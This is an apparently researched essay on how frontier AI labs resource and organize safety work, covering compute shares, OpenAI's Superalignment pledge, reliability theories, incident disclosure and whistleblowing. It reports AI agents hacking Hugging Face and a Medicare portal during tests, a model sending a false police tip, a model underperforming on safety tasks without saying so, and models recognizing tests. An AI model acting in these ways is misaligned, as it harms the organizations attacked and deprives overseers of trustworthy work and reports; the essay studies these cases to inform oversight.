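Human attention can be the scarcest of these. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and people review the roughly 50 with the highest priority, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in September.

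Extra staff are also less useful without extra computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for progress in AI software:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If safety research follows the same formula, doubling a team without giving it more computing raises its output by 46%. The true exponents for safety research may be quite different, since some of it needs few experiments.

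A lab can give its safety teams more computing power by taking it from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which also gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but makes customers wait longer for better models. The option that harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from the finished technology.

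In Gan's baseline case, a lab that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. But they suggest that a lab unwilling to slow its capabilities research could still do a lot for safety by selling less and using the computing power for safety research.

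### What counts as safety

The best current figure for computing comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research led by AI took about 12%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published no comparable figure.

The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing in a single week, not of all its computing. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the figure understates the company's safety effort. That's fair, but it applies less to a team that is waiting for chips to run its experiments.

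The choice of definition matters a lot. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard disclosure and illustrate it with an invented lab. Capabilities research takes 64% of the lab's computing, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4%, and software that checks customers' requests for misuse takes another 4%. Customers and idle machines account for the rest. If the lab counts all of its non-capabilities research as safety, it could truthfully report any of three figures:

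- 4%, for safety research as a share of all computing
- 6%, for safety research as a share of research computing
- 8%, for safety research and misuse checks together as a share of all computing

Much of the work also serves both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a capabilities benefit as capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that a strict rule is useful because companies will relabel their work to get around a limit. It is therefore better to misclassify some harmless research as capabilities than to let capabilities research pass as something else. A safety share calculated this way would be a cautious minimum.

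Counting monitoring as safety work could change the figures even more. OpenAI's new monitoring system has a computing overhead of roughly 20%, so including it could sharply raise the company's safety share of computing power without any new safety experiments. Monitoring is valuable, but it mostly protects against today's models, and a lab also needs research on the next ones.

Figures for staff are worse, because the leading labs don't publish the share of employees who work on safety and outsiders can make only rough estimates. OpenAI's best-known safety team had about 25 members in May 2024, about 3% of the roughly 770 people the company had employed six months earlier. That excludes OpenAI's other safety staff. Anthropic's reassignments in 2026 involved about 250 people, or 5% of a workforce of more than 5,000, but the number who already worked on safety can't be determined from this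 figure.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." This pledge is the clearest test so far of whether a lab delivers the resources it promises for safety.

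In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the team's work all said it never received anything close to that share. It got an ordinary allocation in OpenAI's computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for spare "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

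A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If the formula above applied, a team with 1.5% of the computing power would produce about 31% as much as it would with 20%. If computing power mattered less to its research, with an exponent of 0.2, it would produce about 60% as much.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OODA Loop reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point."

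OpenAI then dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and reassigned its members. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Kahn says their approach puts much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. That's a reasonable research strategy, but OpenAI had promised the computing power for a different one.

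The evidence that the team fell far short is strong. Leike spoke on the record, Kahn's sources agreed on the main point, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The 1% to 2% figure is less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published its accounts and the two investigations may have relied on some of the same sources.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that received 1% in its first year would still have been on schedule.

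The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount in July 2023, while the company kept growing. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's computing power doubled every year and the team used its promised 20% in equal parts over four years. The team's share of the company's current computing power would be 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. No one else on the team had enough political capital to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either the pledge depended on Sutskever's standing, or even he, a co-founder and board member, couldn't get OpenAI to honour it.

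A pledge could avoid most of these problems by promising a number of hours per week on a named type of chip, starting on a stated date. The head of the safety team could use the hours without asking permission, and unused hours would carry over. Only the board could cut the allocation, and it would have to announce any cut publicly. Gan's model gives some support for committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Among the fixed shares he tested, doing so has little downside unless the research also advances capabilities.

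### Closing a team and spreading its work

OpenAI closed two more teams after Superalignment. AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved its members to other teams. The six-person Mission Alignment team, whose job was to turn safety principles into daily practice, lasted 16 months. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a blog post critical of the company, describes the team's closure in February 2026. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganization and said the members would continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

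There is a good argument for placing safety researchers throughout a lab's research teams. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for moving the Superalignment team's researchers into the wider research division after the team closed, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model see problems earlier and can fix them before launch. They also get the newest models and a share of the larger team's computing power. A separate department can end up writing advice that nobody follows on work that every product needs, such as refusal training or security.

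Spreading safety researchers across product teams works less well for research that no current product needs. Suppose OpenAI moves 25 people who study the control of superintelligence into five product teams. Each of their new managers has a launch date, and none has a reason to care if the old research stops. No one is left to request an experiment that needs all 25 people and a large block of computing power, so the work can end without anyone deciding to abandon it.

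An adviser inside a department would have to criticize their own manager to tell executives that the department is unprepared. A small independent group can report that several departments are unprepared without that conflict.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to check, a year later, who is responsible for the team's original question and how much computing power that person controls. For Superalignment, the person responsible soon changed. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over OpenAI's alignment research in May 2024 and left for Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) lists him among eight departures, along with Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

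Since these teams ended, OpenAI has built new monitoring, halted training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This supports its claim that safety can be part of ordinary development. However, all of these measures dealt with models that already existed, and spreading safety work across the company should help with that kind of work.

### Growth and the price of researchers

In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, Arnold asks small labs to stay small until their culture is sound, and to have a plan for keeping that culture as they grow. He would rather a lab stayed small for too long than grew too early, and notes that many valuable startups stayed small for years. A large company can still change, but more of its staff may resist.

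Anthropic has not followed this advice. It began with seven founders in 2021, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 staff, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), so its headcount has doubled about every seven months on average. Even if headcount doubled only once a year and nobody left, half the staff would have been there for less than a year. They would have to learn the company's habits from colleagues who had mostly just learned them too.

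Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. The sample is small and anonymous, but Arnold predicted this difficulty.

A lab that stays small can't afford to train frontier models, so its safety researchers may have to study weaker ones. It also has fewer people to reassign, whereas Anthropic had enough staff to move 150 product engineers to security and related work. Most founders of frontier labs are unwilling to fall behind, which makes Arnold's advice harder for them to follow.

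As labs grow, they also compete for the same few people. In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory and tried to hire researchers from its rivals. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta executives disputed his description. Amodei said Anthropic would not match such offers person by person, because it would be unfair to pay equally talented colleagues very differently.

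The investment firm SignalFire estimated that year that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures suggest that a lab can keep people without offering the most money, and they fit Amodei's view that a reputation for responsibility helps with recruiting. However, they cover all staff, so they don't show whether safety researchers stay.

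High pay for capabilities research makes safety researchers more expensive to hire, because the two fields use many of the same skills. Labs can afford the higher salaries, but universities, nonprofits and government testers mostly can't. As a result, many of the people needed to check the labs end up working for them.

Labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Suppose a safety researcher gets a grant worth $4 million that vests in equal parts over four years. Leaving after one year would mean giving up $3 million, or $9 million if the shares had tripled in value by then. A researcher who loses confidence in the lab may therefore stay for the money. At the tripled price, a decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the same researcher $1.2 million on the whole grant.

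Safety staff who hold shares won't necessarily oppose every delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced one. Shares also give experienced people a reason to stay in teams that need them. But a lab could reduce the conflict of interest by paying mainly cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe, or by letting their share grants continue to vest if they resign over a documented safety concern. OpenAI took a small step in this direction in December 2025, when it reportedly dropped the six-month wait before new employees' first shares vest. The change meant that new employees who left early would forfeit less equity, although the company's aim was probably to attract recruits.

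Altruism doesn't remove the conflict either. Anthropic used to match some early employees' donations of shares three to one. An employee who has pledged half their shares to a charity has less personal wealth at stake, but the charity still gets more if the company grows.

### Whether to join a lab or leave it

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. Buck Shlegeris makes a case for a small safety staff in "Ten people on the inside" (2025). He imagines a lab that is careless about the danger of misaligned AI but gives a little influence to about ten employees who take it seriously. They can't make the company slow down, but they can add safeguards that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way, and collect evidence that might persuade others.

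If he is right, the first ten safety researchers at a lab matter much more than the next ten. A safety-minded person might then do more good at a careless company than at one that already employs hundreds of people like them. But ten people might have very little influence. The Superalignment team had about 25 members, a famous leader and a public promise, and it still couldn't get the chips it asked for.

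Critics reply that these employees benefit a lab more than they benefit the world, because they make it look responsible, help it recruit, and often do work that improves its products. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of the company's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against AI that builds more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned two months earlier.

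Opponents of leaving a lab tend to underestimate its benefits. The public knew little about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power until Leike resigned, and Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was a reply to Coxon. Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Former employees can also take their skills to another lab, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic, so a resignation isn't always a loss to safety research.

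A resignation attracts attention only once, though, whereas someone who stays can object to dangerous decisions every year. And if the most worried people always leave first, the next person to object will have fewer allies. The choice probably depends more on the job than on the company. Someone with their own computing budget and a say in releases has good reason to stay, but someone whose requests executives keep refusing may accomplish more by leaving and explaining why.

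### AI systems as research staff

Hiring matters less if AI can do the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 items, 378 of which were tasks at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did.

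The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "Leading", one level below the top, AI does most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the tasks, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

Claude was in effect grading its own contribution, and the method may miss work that leaves no written record, such as a conversation that changes a project's direction. The rise from under 1% to 26% is harder to dismiss, as long as Anthropic rated both months the same way. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if labs agreed to slow down.

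OpenAI reports similar progress in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also work on safety.

These systems make computing power more important than headcount. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, the agents' work cost roughly $22 an hour. At that price, a safety team with a large computing budget could run hundreds of agents, while a team without one would gain little from them. Promising a safety team more computing power might therefore help it more today than an old promise to hire more researchers.

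But AI may not help safety research as much as it helps capabilities research, because so much of safety research is deciding what to measure. If agents quadrupled research labour in capabilities but only doubled it in safety, Greenblatt's formula implies that capabilities research would go 2.1 times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast. The safety team would then need about 2.3 times as much computing power to keep up.

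That gap may narrow as AI gets better at judgment. gentic.news, summarizing Anthropic's figures, reports that in November 2025 the company's best model chose a better next step than the human researcher in 51% of the research sessions tested. By April 2026 the figure was 64%.

A lab would also have to know that the AI agents doing its research were working as well as they could. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety tasks without saying so. Colleagues usually notice when someone on a human team is unmotivated, but a safety team that relies on thousands of copies of one model could get the same poor work from all of them. The lab would therefore need enough experienced people to repeat some of the agents' experiments, including people who could continue the research if it had to switch the agents off.

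## Whether staff follow the procedures and report problems

A safety team with plenty of researchers and chips still depends on colleagues who don't work on safety. Engineers have to leave monitoring on even when it slows their experiments, and testers have to report strange results even on a Friday evening. Since the 1980s, researchers who study dangerous workplaces have disagreed about whether an organization can get thousands of people to do such things reliably.

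### Two theories of hazardous work

The more hopeful theory comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which all ran complex, hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. The group called these high reliability organizations.

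Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so on seeing a danger, according to *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987). La Porte and Consolini (1991) add in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* that people follow rank in quiet periods, but when the work gets intense, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem.

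Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, found that people in high-reliability organizations treat small failures as possible signs of large ones, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise rather than seniority. In one of their examples, a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck. The crew sent airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and the seaman's superiors commended him at a formal ceremony the next day.

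The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. In these systems, small faults combine in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand (he calls this interactive complexity), and each process sets off the next too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Extra alarms and backups can make things worse because they add parts that can interact. Good management can't fully solve the problem either, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise while tight coupling requires them to strictly follow a central plan, and Perrow doubts that an organization can do both.

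These theories conflict less than they seem. The Berkeley group found that accidents can be rare for years, and Perrow argues that they can't be ruled out. A disaster every 50 years would fit both. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, none of which had ever detonated by accident. He found so many close calls that he judged Perrow's theory the better guide. The choice between the theories matters most for a lab that couldn't recover from its worst accident.

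### How a fault becomes acceptable

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how careful people can gradually move towards disaster without breaking a rule. Engineers expected the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets to stay undamaged. When they found damage after some early flights, they analysed it and judged that enough safety margin remained, and the shuttle flew again. They came to see damage that had once surprised them as normal, and later accepted slightly worse damage too.

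On the night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and seven astronauts died. Vaughan argues that managers followed the procedure for accepting a risk, but that the standard for an acceptable risk had shifted over the years, which she calls the normalization of deviance. She rejects the usual story that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

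A run of successes makes the drift easier. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had come back. Yet a run of 24 successes would still happen 5% of the time if the chance of disaster on each flight were

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.12.$$

The record alone couldn't rule out a 12% risk per flight. A lab with 24 uneventful model launches has even weaker evidence that the next will be safe, because its next model will be more capable than any before it.

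### What the theories predict for a fast-growing lab

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | Accidents become more common if hiring outpaces training, or if junior staff can't stop the work | A lab that grows fast, trains people badly and still has few accidents or near misses |
| Normal accidents | Even careful labs have serious accidents, and their own safety systems contribute to some of them | Careful labs run huge numbers of fast, connected AI agents for many years without one |
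| Normalization of deviance | Staff accept slightly worse behaviour with each model, while the paperwork stays in order | Limits stay where they were, and models sometimes fail them |

Rapid hiring doesn't necessarily make an organization unsafe. In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, Raymond Arnold points out that aircraft carriers rely on 18-year-olds with six months of training. But those recruits learn to operate a ship that changes little from year to year, whereas a lab's recruits have to get used to new models several times a year.

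OpenAI has already failed one of Weick's tests. It released the flattering version of GPT-4o because the numbers were favourable, despite unease among expert testers that would have been enough to stop work on a flight deck.

Perrow's description fits a lab's AI agents well, because thousands of them can share the same code and act faster than anyone can read an alert. His theory suggests building in slack, such as separate systems and compulsory delays. Anthropic adds a little slack by waiting 14 days before it lets a new model help build the next one.

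If a lab tolerates 10% more bad behaviour at each launch than at the previous one, after seven launches it will tolerate almost twice as much ($1.1^7 \approx 1.95$), even though no single decision looked reckless. A lab is especially exposed to this drift if it compares each model with the one already on sale, as OpenAI may have done for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that it still has a limit.

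### Hospitals and biology labs

When Arnold read about high reliability organizations, he was struck by how few good examples there were beyond nuclear power plants, airports and nuclear aircraft carriers. He thinks this is partly due to a lack of research, but mostly because the world is bad at reliability.

Many of Arnold's search results were about hospitals. In 2007, some healthcare organizations decided to learn from the carriers, and 12 years later they claimed to have greatly reduced their errors. Arnold isn't sure he believes them. His main example is Genesis Health System, an Iowa company serving five hospitals, which published a graph of its falling "Serious Safety Event Rate". Arnold doesn't know what the term means and found the company's report vague about it. His generous reading of the graph is that the improvement took eight years of sustained work on management and culture.

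Eight years from when Arnold was writing would be 2031. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, so Arnold concluded that labs needed to start at once.

The eight-year figure is weak evidence about how long a lab would need. It comes from one hospital group's account of its own success, with no comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. A small lab with committed founders might change faster. But Arnold thinks hospitals had the easier job, because they get clear feedback and all their staff badly want to avoid killing a patient.

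Arnold considers biology labs a better comparison, particularly those that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A former lab worker told him that riskier experiments come with stricter rules, which slow the work down. Staff therefore tend to do as little for safety as they can get away with, and leaders argue for the lowest safety category they can defend. Arnold says this is about as good as he could expect from humanity, but he thinks it wasn't good enough, because he considers it fairly likely that the covid pandemic began with a lab leak.

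One conversation can't establish how common this behaviour is, and the origin of covid is still disputed. But frontier labs have the same incentive. The lab itself decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, and a higher rating means more work and a later launch. Labs don't always give in to it, since OpenAI did rate Astra as Critical. But if a lab rated a borderline model one level too low, outsiders would probably never find out.

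Staff who dodge safety rules sometimes have legitimate objections. Arnold admits that many security procedures are "just security theater" and that overzealous testing has put some engineers off. Finding rules that help, and that engineers have good reason to believe in, takes work. A lab that drops its useless rules may get better compliance with the rest.

### Learning without many accidents

A large hospital group can count its mistakes. Suppose it has 40 serious events one year and 20 the next. If its safety hadn't improved, it would have a chance of only about 0.04% of seeing 20 or fewer. Now suppose a lab goes from four serious incidents to two. With no improvement at all, the chance of seeing two or fewer is

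$$e^{-4}\left(1 + 4 + \frac{4^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.24.$$

The lab can't tell from these numbers whether its new procedures work. By the time it has enough incidents to judge, it will be using different models with different dangers.

Test results are a poor substitute for staff who follow the procedures and report problems. After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told Axios that models recognizing a test is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Good results may therefore show only how a model behaves during tests.

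Aviation has too few accidents to measure safety by them alone, a problem it has partly solved by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation workers. It removes names from the reports, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person responsible reports it within ten days. If a lab had 100 near misses for each serious incident, a fall from 400 near misses to 200 would be unmistakable, even though serious incidents would have fallen only from four to two.

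A reporting system works only if people admit their mistakes. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership reported more drug errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer admitting to them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October. Similarly, this doesn't mean OpenAI is less safe than a lab that published none, because the other lab may not have been looking for such cases.

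### How long the companies took to notice

Incident counts are hard to interpret, so how quickly a company notices an accident and tells others about it is often better evidence of how well the company works.

According to Fortune's (2026) timeline of the break-in at Hugging Face, the company disclosed the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

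OpenAI, which was responsible for the break-in, failed to notice it before the victim, Hugging Face, announced it. Once OpenAI knew, it told the public within about a day. It has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates those signals to weeks before the breach.

Two other cases had much longer delays. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month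 delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable," according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

If a company takes a long time to report a breach because nobody there knew about it, the company needs better monitoring. If somebody did know, it needs a rule about who phones the victim and by when. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases did little direct harm, but a company that takes months to report a harmless incident could be equally slow to report a dangerous one.

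### The organizational causes

Aviation investigators often sort the causes of an accident into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and pressures from the wider organization. Public information about the Hugging Face breach partly covers the first three. OpenAI had left its customer safeguards off during the test, and its staff didn't act in time on early signals. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

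OpenAI's technical report focuses on technical lessons and mostly leaves out the organizational causes. It groups its fixes under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response, and mentions a separate, continuing review of how the company responds to alignment incidents in training. An account of the organizational causes would explain who approved the test without safeguards, who saw the early signals, what else those people had to do that week, and whether anyone who was worried knew whom to call.

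Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by Governance Intelligence, thinks the picture of a rogue AI distracts from such choices. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. This is a useful correction, but he goes too far in adding that the system simply followed its instructions, since nobody had told it to attack a real company. OpenAI's staff chose the test conditions, but the model's behaviour under them was still a serious problem.

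OpenAI was slow to explain itself at first. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that when executives at other AI companies asked for details, OpenAI promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, followed by a technical report. It kept that promise about a month later, and the report was frank enough to embarrass the company.

There is some evidence for all three theories. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, which fits Perrow's theory because accidents at three companies suggest a problem with the technology or a practice they share. The missed signals fit the Berkeley group's view that reliable organizations investigate small anomalies. Vaughan's theory, normalization of deviance, applies if OpenAI's staff had seen similar signals before and got used to them, but outsiders don't know whether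 they had. If nobody was looking, the cause was ordinary neglect, and more monitoring would be a better remedy than a change of culture.

### Where a worried employee can go

An employee who sees a problem would normally start with a manager, then try the safety team or a confidential channel. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. The route to the board mattered because the officer also helped lead the company's research. OpenAI has a hotline where staff can raise concerns. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only lab it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

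Leopold Aschenbrenner's case illustrates why a written channel may not be enough. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and wrote a memo criticizing the company's security. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he received a warning after sharing the memo with board members, and that OpenAI later fired him for an alleged leak. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but any colleagues who believed Aschenbrenner had a reason to keep quiet.

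Employees who wanted to speak out also faced pressure to stay silent when they left. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that the *New York Times* valued at about $1.7 million.

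Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. So if someone left OpenAI before then and stayed silent, outsiders can infer very little about what that person thought of its safety.

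On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter accused AI companies of stifling criticism, as The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported. It asked the companies to:

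- give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- allow staff to discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The signers' main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

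California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of that gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

But this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to officials or to people inside the company with suitable authority. An ordinary engineer who notices that a monitor is off may not qualify. The law also doesn't cover someone who posts a warning on social media. It would be better to protect everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, since a lab can't predict who will notice a problem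 first.

### The July 2026 letter

In late July 2026, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatures grew quickly. One version lists 1,171 employees, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers warn that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

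They were asking only for the ability to slow down, which made the letter easy for leaders to sign. Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The letter is therefore poor evidence of dissent. A junior employee risked little by signing a statement that the boss had also signed and that criticized no employer. The letter is better evidence that people at the top of the labs also worry about the pace. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

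It is hard to say how widely staff share this worry. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so the signers are at most about a quarter of the staff at the labs involved, and probably a much smaller share. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or wanted something stronger.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He thought Anthropic's staff understood how much was at stake but raced anyway, while OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed it. A reporter who interviewed him said on a programme carried by TPT that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

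Coxon didn't allege a specific breach. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The Next Web notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He also argued that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone, and suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary.

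Samuel Marks, a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, replied the next day in a personal capacity. He recommended Coxon's posts and confirmed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He wrote that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Marks is helping to carry out this approach, called bootstrapped alignment, but doesn't sound confident in it.

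He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the purpose of the July letter, which he had signed. His claim is much stronger than the letter's own wording. Marks said he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Evan Hubinger also backed Coxon, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

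Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, and said it supported a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace releases. Citing the policy was awkward because Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development from that policy in February. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did respond, writing that the moment called for "extreme caution".

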